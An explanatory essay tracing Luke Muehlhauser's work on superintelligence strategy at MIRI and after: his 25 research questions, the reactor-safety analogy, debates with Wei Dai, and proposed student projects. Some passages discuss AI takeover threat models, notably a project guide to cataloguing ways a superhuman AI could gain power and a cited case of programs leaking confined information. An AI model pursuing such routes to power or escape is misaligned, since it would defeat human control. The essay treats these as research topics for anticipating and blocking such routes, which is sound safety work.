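# Luke Muehlhauser on how to study superintelligence strategy and which questions matter

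## The strategic questions Muehlhauser set out in 2012

Luke Muehlhauser is an American researcher and grantmaker who works on the risks of advanced AI. From late 2011 to 2015 he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. He then joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and came to lead its grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. In both jobs he faced the problem of how to prepare for superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Anyone who wants its arrival to go well has to choose what to do before it exists. Strategy research is the attempt to make better choices by studying how advanced AI is likely to develop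 and which actions now would improve the outcome.

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser said he had gone from intern to researcher to head of the organisation within nine months of first contacting it. He also explained why the work strained people's reasoning so much: "We can't try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out."

MIRI feared an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design and soon far exceeds human ability. In *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), Muehlhauser quoted the researcher Daniel Dewey's short argument for this worry. Dewey argued that an explosion is very likely because hardware and software keep improving, human brains are probably far below the upper limit on intelligence, and most AIs would have economic reasons to become more intelligent. He also argued that human values are complex and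 fragile, so an AI will share little of them unless its designers devote significant resources to building them in. A bad explosion is therefore the default. Dewey thought a good one was probably possible too, partly because formal proofs are reliable enough that a system might rewrite itself many times and keep its goals.

Even sympathetic colleagues found this too confident. Muehlhauser opened a series of posts, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), on Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. In the comments, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which often worked with MIRI, recalled that his colleagues gave each step (AI this century, then an intelligence explosion, then doom) a probability between 20 and 80 percent. He thought these multiplied to 10 or 20 percent. That is still an enormous risk, but it is much less clear what anyone should do about it.

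### Three kinds of research

In its plans for that year, MIRI (2013) sorted its past work into three kinds. One was expository research, which means writing up clearly what specialists already know but have only said in conversation or scattered across mailing lists. An example is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a survey that Muehlhauser wrote with his colleague Anna Salamon. In the video, he guessed that the conceptual work was already done for 30 to 40 papers that no one had yet written.

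Strategy research, which Muehlhauser also calls strategic research, is the attempt to learn something new about how technologies will evolve and which interventions look most promising. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did this in 2012 by examining past predictions of when AI would arrive.

Friendly AI research aims at a self-improving AI that stays stable and has humane values. One of its problems is the "Löbian obstacle". An AI about to replace itself with a better version would try to prove that its successor reasons soundly. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. So the AI can't fully verify a successor that reasons by the same rules. Mathematicians can state this problem exactly and tell when it has been solved. Strategy research has no such test, so it is fair to ask what funders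 get for their money.

### The case of the reactor study

In a short June 2012 post titled "Strategic research on AI risk", Muehlhauser argued that analyzing AI might help people anticipate problems, and that without analysis they would be acting blindly. His example was Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor whose analysis of nuclear power plants anticipated details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

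The history supports Muehlhauser on Rasmussen but gives much less support to the comparison with AI. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Rasmussen and the government official Saul Levine spent three years and $3 million on the report, which appeared in 1975. Their main tool was the fault tree. The engineer starts from a disaster, such as a loss of cooling, and lists what could cause it, then what could cause each of those things, down to single pumps and valves. The engineer then uses recorded failure rates for those parts to calculate the probability of the disaster. For example, if cooling fails only when two independent pumps both fail, and each fails once in a hundred attempts, the chance is one in ten thousand.

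In the study, Rasmussen's team identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as large contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and Three Mile Island involved both. Staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island pointed out in the *TMI-2 Reports Summary* (1979) that the team had discussed a relief valve that fails to close, and had estimated how often this happens from experience with real valves. The team had also written that emergency cooling would normally start, and that operators would have to act to prevent a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the operators turned off the emergency cooling.

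Rasmussen's probability estimates held up less well than his accident scenarios. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether his probabilities were too high or too low, and thought he had greatly understated the margins of error. The commission's staff calculated that his best estimates implied a 13 percent chance of an accident by the time of Three Mile Island, and his upper estimates an 80 percent chance. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so the implied rate ranged from one accident in roughly 2,900 reactor-years to one in 250, which is so wide that it would be hard for any accident record to contradict it.

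The study's clearest practical success came at the Surry plant in Virginia, one of the reactors the team used as a model. The fault trees revealed a weak link, the plant changed its inspections, and the probability of one major type of accident fell by a factor of 20. But Rasmussen had the blueprints, parts and maintenance records of an existing reactor, whereas in 2012 nobody had a design for a superintelligence or a failure rate for any of its parts.

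MIRI looked into the comparison. Muehlhauser had asked Jonah Sinick to build the best case that nobody can know what to do about AI so far ahead. In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* (2013), Sinick reported that the episode had little relevance, because many people already worried about reactors, the subject was highly specialised, and the study made a huge number of small predictions, some of which were bound to look good later. He also found that the reactor designs in the study did not include the Three Mile Island type. He didn't count this in Rasmussen's favour, though it suggests that the insight carried over from one design to another. The two designs were similar, however, since both were water-cooled.

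In emails later published in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), Muehlhauser responded to the finding by saying that the case needed no more research. He had already told Sinick that he and Salamon had cut the Rasmussen passage from their survey because they had no time to check it. The draft wrongly placed the study before any nuclear accident. Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* describes an accident and fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the year the study came out.

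When Sinick listed his historical cases in *Can we know what to do about AI?: An Introduction* (2013), a reader objected that many of them are famous because somebody turned out to be right, so the proportion of successes among them means almost nothing. Even good foresight can go unused. According to the commission's staff, regulators took the 1975 report as praise for their work and kept preparing for large pipe breaks. In 1979, a small leak wrecked a reactor.

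The remark about acting blindly still holds, because it never depended on Rasmussen. But it is a weaker claim, since it shows that some analysis is better than none without showing how much is worth doing or on which subjects.

### Twenty-five questions

Muehlhauser had listed the subjects two months earlier in *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered*, the part of the series that he posted on 1 April 2012. It has 25 questions "in no particular order". Thirteen came from his 2011 essay, and most of the others came from a workshop after the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference. He asked readers which three to five would be easiest to make progress on. The table sorts all 25 by subject and keeps his numbers.

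| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Forecasting and takeoff | Methods for predicting technology (1); economic models of brain emulations and self-improving systems (12); how hard a takeoff will be (20) |
| Which technologies to encourage | Speeding some technologies and slowing others (2); what AI gains from neuroscience (15); safe uploading of brains (16); AIs that only answer questions (22) |
| Races, governments and secrecy | What is safe to discuss (3); arms races (4); dealing with governments and companies (8); security (17); stabilising the world to buy time (19) |
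| Friendly AI itself | What to leave for an AI to solve (11); keeping the team altruistic (13); how hard the problem is (14); hazards inside computations (23) |
| Money, people and priorities | Raising public rationality (5); attracting support (6); which interventions come first (7); where donors do most good (9); AI against other risks to humanity (10); recruitment (18); strategy against object-level progress (21) |
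| How to answer strategy questions | Better procedures (24); lessons from other fields (25) |

The question of forecasting methods was the best suited to ordinary empirical work. Muehlhauser conceded that no reliable method for long-range technological forecasting existed, and suggested going through old predictions to see whether the accurate ones came from particular kinds of people or circumstances. His 2011 essay also mentions a database of performance curves, which track how the cost or power of a technology changes over time. These curves work well for computer chips. But in 2012 there was no agreed measure of general machine intelligence to plot, so the curves could be used to predict when hardware would be cheap but were little use for predicting when anyone would know what software to run on it.

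The takeoff question asks how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it; a "hard" takeoff is a very fast one. Muehlhauser split it into two parts. The first is whether intelligence consists mainly of algorithms or of content. If it depends mostly on a few good algorithms, a system that finds better ones could improve very quickly, but if it depends on a vast stock of learned knowledge, the system has to acquire that knowledge first. The second is how much progress depends on slow physical experiments, since a mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its cell cultures to grow. Economists can model both parts, but without a self-improving AI to observe, they had to base their numbers on other things, such as economic growth. The Oxford researcher, who answered most of Muehlhauser's questions in a line or two each, wrote that there was little useful data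 on takeoff and recommended scenarios over probabilities. That has started to change. Forethought's *Our research* lists a March 2025 paper on the same issue by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, written when AI companies were already using AI to speed up their own research.

Question 2 concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This is easy to apply to vaccines, but in 2012 it was hard to apply to whole brain emulation, which the Oxford Martin School's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2007) defines as one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported that the vast majority of participants in a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. She suggested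 it might be safer because people understand human psychology, so they could choose whom to emulate and design institutions to keep the emulations honest. Emulations running fast and in many copies could also monitor stranger AIs. The danger is that the research first produces "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular person's brain and might have no human values.

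Engineers can measure progress in brain scanning and computing power, but they couldn't predict which of the two products would arrive first, because nobody knew how much of the brain one has to understand before copying it. The Oxford researcher still favored pushing emulation, starting with scanning. The AI systems that have since taken the lead are neural networks trained mostly on text, and they don't copy anyone's brain. AI development has so far bypassed a question that received a good deal of careful thought.

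There was at least some history to consult on arms races and governments. Muehlhauser expected governments to race once they saw human-level AI as feasible, and he cited a 2009 proposal by the MIRI researcher Carl Shulman for states to control its development jointly. The Oxford researcher suggested borrowing measures that had calmed traditional arms races and adding commercial ones, such as having rival companies own each other's stock. On dealing with governments, Muehlhauser pointed to Eric Drexler, who founded the field of molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s. Muehlhauser said his rough impression was that Drexler's mention of a "grey goo" catastrophe alarmed the public, which made it harder for researchers on harmless nanomaterials to get funding, and that those researchers then kept Drexler from having much influence on the US government's nanotechnology programme. If that is right,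 people who publicise the risk of an AI catastrophe may lose the cooperation of AI researchers, though this is a single case with several possible explanations.

Secrecy is harder to study, because nobody can take back a publication that turns out to be harmful. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that much of MIRI's technical agenda should stay secret. His essay explains that most work on safe designs would also help people build unsafe ones. The Oxford researcher saw little advantage in secrecy, given how much was already public. They disagreed about what a stranger might do with a theorem, and there are few historical records of that.

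The last two questions came from Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular contributor to Less Wrong, who wanted to know how to answer the other 23. Dai proposed that some people specialise in new strategic insights and others in keeping track of the whole picture, so that decision-makers would not be tempted to overweight their own ideas. He also asked whether there was a better way to combine several people's probability estimates. There was evidence that averaging helps. According to Sinick's notes on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, which he sent to Muehlhauser in 2013, the average of several experts' political forecasts beats the typical expert's by 15 to 20 percent. Sinick also noted that people forecast best where they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do every morning, but superintelligence strategists get almost none.

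Question 21 is about the value of strategy research compared with object-level progress, which means work on the problem itself, such as a theorem about how a self-improving AI could keep its goals. The answer determines whether the other questions are worth studying. Strategy research helps only when it changes what somebody does. As a hypothetical example, suppose an institute can spend a fifth of its yearly budget on a study that has a one-in-four chance of revealing a project twice as good as its current one. The remaining four-fifths then does 1.25 times as much good per dollar on average, and 0.8 times 1.25 is 1, so the institute would do as well without the study. If the study's finding holds for five years, however, the institute spends 4.8 years of budget at 1.25 and gets 6 years' worth of results instead of 5.

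The answer depends on how likely a study is to find something and how long the finding lasts. Muehlhauser had no figures for either. His 2011 essay includes a similar question about timing, whether to spend seven years building money and support before hiring researchers or to start the research at once. The Oxford researcher replied to question 21 that both kinds of work were needed, closely connected, and possibly with more strategy work than was then being done. Within a year, MIRI went the other way and gave most of its research budget to mathematics.

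## Why he moved MIRI towards technical research, 2013–2014

MIRI announced the change in April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. It would do less public outreach, because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a new centre at Cambridge were taking that up with the prestige of their universities behind them. It would also shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

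Muehlhauser still saw value in strategy research, and in the plan MIRI rated more of it as highly valuable if it was done well. Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had just spent most of three months on the economics of an intelligence explosion. Strategy still got only a minority of the research budget, mainly because good work was hard to buy. Very few people knew enough and reasoned well enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because the specialists had written little down.

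Muehlhauser had told Wei Dai in 2012 why it was hard to recruit strategists. When he said that MIRI needed them, he heard from many people who had thought about the subject for a month and read fewer than 100 pages. MIRI could tell whether one of them could help only after that person had read about 500 pages and spent months talking to the staff. Mathematicians could show they were useful much sooner, by making a good comment on a problem.

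MIRI also claimed that its lead over other groups was largest in Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the theory, and researchers came to MIRI's workshops to work on it. FHI was already studying strategy, and its director, Nick Bostrom, was writing a book on the subject.

The last reason was that mathematics attracts academic attention more easily than strategy research does. A strategy paper on AI risk is speculative, draws on several disciplines, and rests on assumptions that many academics don't share, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting those assumptions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI's first workshop, a four-person meeting in November 2012, had produced work of this kind. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a formal language able to express arithmetic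 can't define truth for its own sentences. The workshop participants found what MIRI called a loophole, a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences and can describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, though never exactly.

This argument is about how one small institute should spend its next dollar, not how much the research is worth. For example, a good strategy paper might do ten times as much good as a good theorem. But if $5,000, roughly what MIRI paid for a small workshop, has a one-in-fifty chance of producing the paper and a one-in-four chance of producing the theorem, the expected returns are 0.2 and 0.25, measured in theorems, so the institute should pay for the theorem. A funder who knew more good strategists could accept the whole argument and still fund strategy.

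The point about academic attention is the weakest, because a mathematician's interest in a problem isn't evidence that solving it would make AI safer. MIRI used the same point to favour mathematics over philosophical questions about Friendly AI that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how an AI could work out what humanity values. Choosing problems this way steers researchers towards well-defined ones, whether or not they are the important ones.

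Muehlhauser moved MIRI towards technical research partly because he thought it would help with strategy research. He explained this in October 2013 at a meeting with Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky thought civilisation wasn't going to make AI friendly on its own, so MIRI had to do it. Muehlhauser partly agreed, but he also expected certain strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems. And he thought technical work attracted cleverer people, whom he could then get to think about strategy. He was already signing up workshop participants for a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*.

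### Wei Dai's objections

Dai thought MIRI should do it directly. They argued about this in September 2013 in the comments on Dai's *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). In the post, Dai had worried that even a team meant only to study whether Friendly AI was feasible might grow too attached to the project to give it up, or that some members might leave with dangerous knowledge. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI was still years away from recruiting such a team. Dai then asked why MIRI was making almost no effort to interest people in strategy.

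Muehlhauser said this was wrong, because he had begun the series that included the 25 questions, MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years, and most of its publications were about strategy. Dai admitted he had overlooked the work on MIRI's own blog, but he still thought MIRI was exaggerating how much effort strategy research took. He found it fairly easy to write up his ideas as blog posts, and readers liked them.

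Muehlhauser had the impression that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of those ideas. Finding an insight that was new to them took far more work, and he wasn't sure that Bostrom's book contained one, even after many person-years of effort. Muehlhauser meant ideas that would surprise a handful of specialists, while Dai meant arguments that anybody could read and build on. Newcomers who want to add to the public discussion only have to catch up with what is public, so Dai thought MIRI was wrong to discourage people by telling them they had to match the specialists first.

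Dai also called it crazy that Yudkowsky and Shulman had thought of so much and never written it down. Outsiders couldn't check their ideas, so he doubted that the ideas were a good guide even for MIRI's own decisions.

Muehlhauser agreed that the situation was bad, and said he had been trying to fix it since he arrived in April 2011. More pay wouldn't have made Yudkowsky and Shulman write faster. He had paid people to interview them and write up the notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself, and he also had to run MIRI. The few others who could do it, such as Nick Beckstead at FHI, were busy. Yudkowsky's time was also valuable elsewhere. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI, they most often named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

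Dai drew the opposite conclusion from these failures. He argued that if the specialists were never going to write much down, other people would have to redo the work in public. He also pointed out that the 2013 plan had dismissed further expository research, the kind that would have helped. Muehlhauser conceded the inconsistency and changed the published text, which now casts doubt only on expository work "of the kind we can easily purchase", by which he meant basic introductions that 20 or more people could write.

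Later that month Muehlhauser tried a method that took less work, posting some quick thoughts on whether raising human intelligence would help with Friendly AI. Readers challenged an aside about IQ and atheism, and he had to remind them that he meant the post as a rough sketch. He judged the experiment a failure, although one reader replied that the post had been useful. This is weak evidence against Dai, since Muehlhauser himself had listed 18 of Dai's posts as relevant to strategy.

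Dai also denied that MIRI should prefer mathematics because it attracted academic attention more easily. That would be a reason only if the attention did about as much good as attention to strategy, and he suspected that it did harm. People drawn in by the theory might switch to making AI more capable, and their papers would attract others who had no interest in safety. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the research was dangerous. Muehlhauser didn't answer this in the thread, but suggested discussing it in person with Yudkowsky when Dai came to town a few days later. Dai looked forward to it, but asked him to bear in mind that Yudkowsky was much better at arguing in real time.

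Muehlhauser also argued that safety effort helps even if Friendly AI is extremely hard. He asked whether Dai would rather have an AI with 120 points of safety effort in it than one with 40. Dai said this wasn't clear. He argued that an AI indifferent to people would be a disaster, but one whose designers almost succeeded could be worse, because goals that produce vast suffering lie close to good goals in the space of possible designs. Muehlhauser thought Dai had already persuaded him of this in an earlier discussion. He restated the problem as a trade-off, asking how much an attempt at Friendly AI raises the chance of a near miss and how much of a rise is acceptable.

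Suppose an attempt raises the chance of a good outcome by g and the chance of a near miss by m, and that the alternative in both cases is an indifferent AI. If a good outcome is better than indifference by G, and a near miss is worse than indifference by B, the attempt is worth making only if g × G is greater than m × B. When G and B are equal, an attempt that adds three percentage points to the chance of success and four to the chance of a near miss does more harm than good. Extra effort can raise both g and m, so we can't draw a conclusion from the comparison between 120 points and 40 without estimating g and m.

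Muehlhauser thought that work on Friendly AI was the best way to get such estimates. He also hoped it would show how hard the problem was, what kinds of researchers it needed, and whether a company like Google could take over most of it. When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, Muehlhauser answered "Very little so far," explaining that MIRI hadn't been doing this for long. That was a fair reply after less than a year, but it meant that his most distinctive reason for the change had no support yet.

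### The 2014 plan

At the October meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei questioned whether MIRI's approach suited the AI that people were likely to build. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was studying systems designed for safety from the ground up, and Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing its results to an ordinary AI project 30 years later. Steinhardt thought that with more safety research, engineers could add safety later, and he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

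Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked about a vision system built by statistical learning, whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use one as a component, but he doubted that anyone could add a safe architecture to a finished system made of such parts. If he was right, MIRI's results would mainly help a project that took MIRI's approach from the start. The leading AI companies have since built their systems with machine learning, so no such project took the lead.

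By June 2014, Muehlhauser was more confident than he had been the year before. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he proposed to finish a few pending strategy projects and then cut back further on strategy work. FHI would do most of this work, along with the Cambridge centre and the new Future of Life Institute "if they hire researchers", so MIRI was leaving the subject largely to a single university institute.

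His evidence was that MIRI had made progress on many parts of Friendly AI theory and still had plenty of problems to work on. The university groups had also done well at outreach, and he had heard that AI researchers who now took the risk seriously were asking what they and their students could work on. He concluded that MIRI had tested and validated its new focus and should grow, with a stretch goal of raising $1.7 million that year.

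The researchers' question is good evidence that people wanted a technical agenda. The progress shows that mathematicians could make headway on the problems MIRI set, but not that their results would make a real AI safer. Neither is evidence about how much strategy research was worth. The workshops also weakened MIRI's 2013 case by showing that newcomers to Friendly AI research, too, had catching up to do. They found it hard to contribute without better tutorials and more time, so MIRI would now invite mostly veterans.

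### MIRI's later turn to policy

Technical research stayed at the centre of MIRI's work after Muehlhauser left in 2015. In 2017 the institute moved its main effort to a new programme with much more engineering in it. Muehlhauser's successor, Nate Soares, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had largely failed. That judgement did not cover the mathematics Muehlhauser had chosen, but by early 2024 MIRI thought that researchers across the whole field, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed and were very unlikely to succeed in time.

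MIRI had already changed course in 2023. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Public communication would support that aim, and technical research became a lower priority. The release of ChatGPT had made the public and officials more receptive than MIRI expected. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) reported that the institute was expanding its communications staff and starting a team to research technical governance. This team studies questions such as how governments could monitor AI development and shut it down, which is close to what Muehlhauser had called strategy research. It had six new papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

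The institute now also addresses the general public. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book on the same theme in September 2025, and a congressman held it up in the US Congress the following January (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*).

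In *robo's Shortform*, a pseudonymous series of posts on Less Wrong, robo (2024) complained that from 2013 to 2023 people who feared dangerous AI responded by researching how to build AI, thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban, and weren't ready when the public proved fairly receptive to regulation. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since nobody knows whether officials would have listened in 2013. But people can draw up plans before anyone wants them, and Muehlhauser's 2012 list already included questions about arms races, governments and how to buy time.

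His argument that technical work would teach MIRI something about strategy has held up better than seemed likely in 2013. He had hoped to learn how hard Friendly AI was, and MIRI's pessimism about the answer is one reason it turned to governments. But MIRI took about ten years to learn this, and Dai had warned that technical work was an inefficient way to do so. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, although she wanted more of it to be work that regulators could use, such as safety standards.

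## How he proposed to study the questions, 2013–2015

While Muehlhauser was cutting strategy research's share of MIRI's budget, he kept looking for cheaper ways to do the research. In a review MIRI published in February 2014, he went through everything it had released on strategy in 2013 and tried to judge what that work had achieved.

MIRI had still done a good deal of strategy research despite its shift to mathematics. It had released four papers of its own, four papers written for journals, four chapters in an academic book, nine in-depth blog posts, 14 short posts and 16 interviews with experts. Its staff had also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book.

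A typical in-depth post took between 10 and 60 hours and a typical short post between 5 and 25, but an interview took only a few. At those rates, the 23 posts took between 160 and 890 hours, or at most about five months of one person's working time. The programme was small, so its results are a poor guide to what a large one might find.

Muehlhauser had no measure of success apart from web traffic, so he relied on his own impressions and a few conversations with readers. The interviews had introduced MIRI to useful experts, and people often told him that a post had clarified something. Interviews also attracted readers. One with Hadi Esmaeilzadeh about "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off to save power, got about 13,500 page views, nearly as many as the most popular in-depth post.

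He was less satisfied with what MIRI itself had learned. In another interview, Greg Morrisett, an expert on secure software, agreed with MIRI that mathematical proofs make a system safer without guaranteeing its safety. Muehlhauser counted this as weak confirmation of MIRI's assumptions. It is weak because Morrisett would probably have said the same thing whether or not MIRI was right about superintelligence. The Esmaeilzadeh interview slightly changed Muehlhauser's view of how long chips would keep improving, and one with Josef Urban slightly changed his view of automated mathematics. Most of the studies meant to discover something new changed his views only a little.

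### What ten theses would buy

Muehlhauser attributed this to a shortage of strong evidence about the distant future that was easy to get. He thought researchers had found most of the easy insights about superintelligence in the previous 15 years, and that these weren't enough for anyone to know what to do. He wrote in the MIRI review that a single 2:1 update on a question that matters for strategy, such as how fast a takeoff would be, might take as much work as ten PhD theses, and that people had to be prepared for this.

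A 2:1 update is evidence twice as likely to appear if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Under Bayes's rule, it doubles the odds of the hypothesis. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance has odds of 1:1, which become 2:1, or 67 percent. Someone who gives it 10 percent has odds of 1:9, which become 2:9, or about 18 percent.

Three independent updates in the same direction multiply the odds by eight, which raises the 50 percent belief to 89 percent and the 10 percent belief to 47 percent. At Muehlhauser's rate of ten theses per update, this would require 30 theses. It would also require luck, because if each batch of ten points to the right answer two times in three, all three batches will do so only about 30 percent of the time. The batches also have to rest on different evidence, since three that analyse the same economic data aren't worth much more than one.

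Whether ten theses are worth the money depends on how much other spending they could redirect. Suppose a funder must choose between a project that helps only if takeoff is fast and an equally good one that helps only if it is slow. If the funder thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, it picks the right project half the time. If the research shifts the odds to 2:1 in either direction, the funder picks the right project two times in three. If the research takes a share c of the budget, the funder comes out ahead when (1 − c) × 2/3 is greater than 1/2, that is, when c is below a quarter.

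If a thesis costs $250,000, ten cost $2.5 million, so the funder needs a budget of more than $10 million. MIRI raised about $1.24 million in 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015), so ten theses would have taken two years of its income. A large foundation could have paid for them easily.

The same research doesn't help a funder who faces this choice but starts with a 10 percent belief in a fast takeoff. Even three updates towards a fast takeoff raise that belief only to 47 percent, so the funder still picks the slow-takeoff project. But if the funder is considering a precaution that is justified whenever a fast takeoff has at least a 15 percent chance, a single update, from 10 to 18 percent, is enough to change the decision. The value of the research therefore depends on how close a belief is to the point where somebody would act differently.

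Bostrom made a related case for strategic analysis in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. He argued that it is especially valuable when people don't know whether their actions would help or hurt. Suppose an action would do as much good if a hypothesis is true as it would do harm if the hypothesis is false. The action is worth nothing on average if the hypothesis is 50 percent likely, but a third of its full value if the hypothesis is 67 percent likely. Evidence that favors the hypothesis 2:1 is enough to produce that shift, so it can be well worth the effort of finding it.

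The figure of ten theses was only Muehlhauser's impression. He extrapolated it from blog posts and interviews that took hours or days, not from theses he had commissioned. He was describing how much those posts and interviews changed the views of people at MIRI, who had already thought about the subject for years. A newcomer might learn far more from the same work. Some questions may also take much less effort to answer than others, which an average doesn't show.

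### Interviews, write-ups and student projects

Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI should stop taking on large strategy projects. It would instead write up what specialists already knew and describe open questions for others to study. Explaining the backlog that Dai had complained about five months earlier took less work than doing new research and explaining that too.

Muehlhauser wanted to decide what to write first by talking to intelligent critics from the groups MIRI hoped to influence, such as AI researchers and very wealthy donors. MIRI would write answers to their objections, then find out which objections remained and why. He hoped this would sometimes reveal mistakes in MIRI's own views. This method is a good way to find gaps in an argument, but it can't supply the missing evidence about the future.

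He also planned at least four interviews a month. MIRI beat that target by publishing 54 in 2014, but its staff had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014. Although interviews took fewer resources than any other method he had found, by mid-2014, about a year after he began using them heavily, MIRI had made them a low priority because of "apparent diminishing returns".

The most scalable idea was to give students defined projects. Many graduate students were asking MIRI for strategy topics, though professors were not, and some of the students' advisers told Muehlhauser that they spent a lot of time finding good projects. Nick Beckstead had set a precedent by writing a philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, partly because of conversations with FHI.

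This also changes what the ten theses cost MIRI, because the university pays for the student and MIRI pays only for the hours it takes to describe the project. But students need supervisors and journals that will accept the topic, so they are likely to choose the strategic questions that already look like ordinary academic ones.

### The 2014 list and the project guides

Muehlhauser published his list of projects on his personal website in 2014 as "How to study superintelligence strategy". Its first title was probably "Some studies which could improve our strategic picture of superintelligence", the wording preserved in a link from AI Impacts' *Multipolar Research Projects*. He had said in the review that such descriptions were meant to give students research they could do to clarify superintelligence strategy.

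He also helped write longer guides to single projects, each covering the method, past work, people to consult and journals that might publish the result. The guides begin with a warning that their authors have no strong reasons to think they have chosen the best methods.

In one *Project guide*, Amanda House and Muehlhauser proposed studying whether people with very high IQs are also better at philosophy and metacognition (monitoring and correcting one's own thinking). Embryo selection might one day produce much more intelligent people. If those people were no better at philosophy or metacognition, they might speed up advanced AI more than they sped up the work of making it safe.

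For metacognition, the researcher would start from the psychologist Keith Stanovich's theory, which separates raw mental processing from the reflective habits that direct it. The researcher would ask Stanovich which of his predictions he hadn't yet tested, then give volunteers some tests on which a high IQ should help and some on which it shouldn't. This would be a normal psychology study, and House and Muehlhauser pointed out that the paper needn't mention the consequences for AI, since psychology journals wouldn't care about them. Leaving them out would avoid a problem with strategy papers, which is that many academics reject the assumptions behind them.

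The philosophical half of the project is much weaker. The researcher has to decide which philosophical positions are correct before measuring whether clever people hold them. House and Muehlhauser tentatively suggested atheism, which 72.8 percent of respondents in a survey of philosophers accepted. But a link between IQ and atheism would show only that clever people tend to agree with most philosophers about God, not that they could solve the open philosophical problems in Friendly AI.

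Muehlhauser wrote another *Project guide*, on how an AI could gain power, with Katja Grace, who had written a study of progress in algorithms for MIRI the year before. They wanted a researcher with a broad knowledge of computer science and robotics to assume an AI that outperforms people in every cognitive job and list concrete ways it might gain influence over world affairs.

The researcher first collects ideas from online discussions, specialists and science fiction, then checks how plausible each idea is and works out some of the details. Before publishing, the researcher has to make sure the list doesn't include any non-obvious destructive acts that people could carry out without a superintelligence. The last steps are to write an academic summary of each path and draw any general lessons.

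Grace and Muehlhauser thought such a list would help people block particular routes, for instance through surveillance or better security, and judge whether blocking them was feasible. They cited a precedent from computer security, where Butler Lampson described how a program could leak information it was supposed to keep confined, and no one detected such an attack in the wild until a couple of decades later.

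They also expected people to take AI risk more seriously if they could read about conceivable scenarios rather than abstract models. This aim can work against the first one, because a vivid story often makes an event seem more likely than it is. The list would have the same limits as the reactor study's accident scenarios, and it would also lack failure rates. It could show that an AI has several routes to power, but not how likely they are or that blocking all of them would be enough.

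### Who used the list

The Future of Life Institute credited Muehlhauser's list of questions in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015), a guide for potential applicants for its research grants. The institute didn't mark which questions came from him. One question continues work he had begun in 2013, when he posted initial findings on how well people plan for future decades and how well policymakers would handle general AI. The institute wanted a broad study of which problems civilisations handle well or badly, modelled on two books about accidents, Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. The study would help people estimate how well humanity would cope with superintelligence.

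Several other projects in the survey use history as evidence. The Tauri Group, a think tank, had reviewed more than 1,000 technological forecasts for the US Department of Defense and compared their accuracy by method, source and time frame. The institute suggested doing the same for long-range predictions by futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. Another project would examine whether most early AI scientists really believed that AI was close. A 1973 survey suggested that only a few did. If many had believed it and still ignored safety, that would be a bad sign for how their successors would behave.

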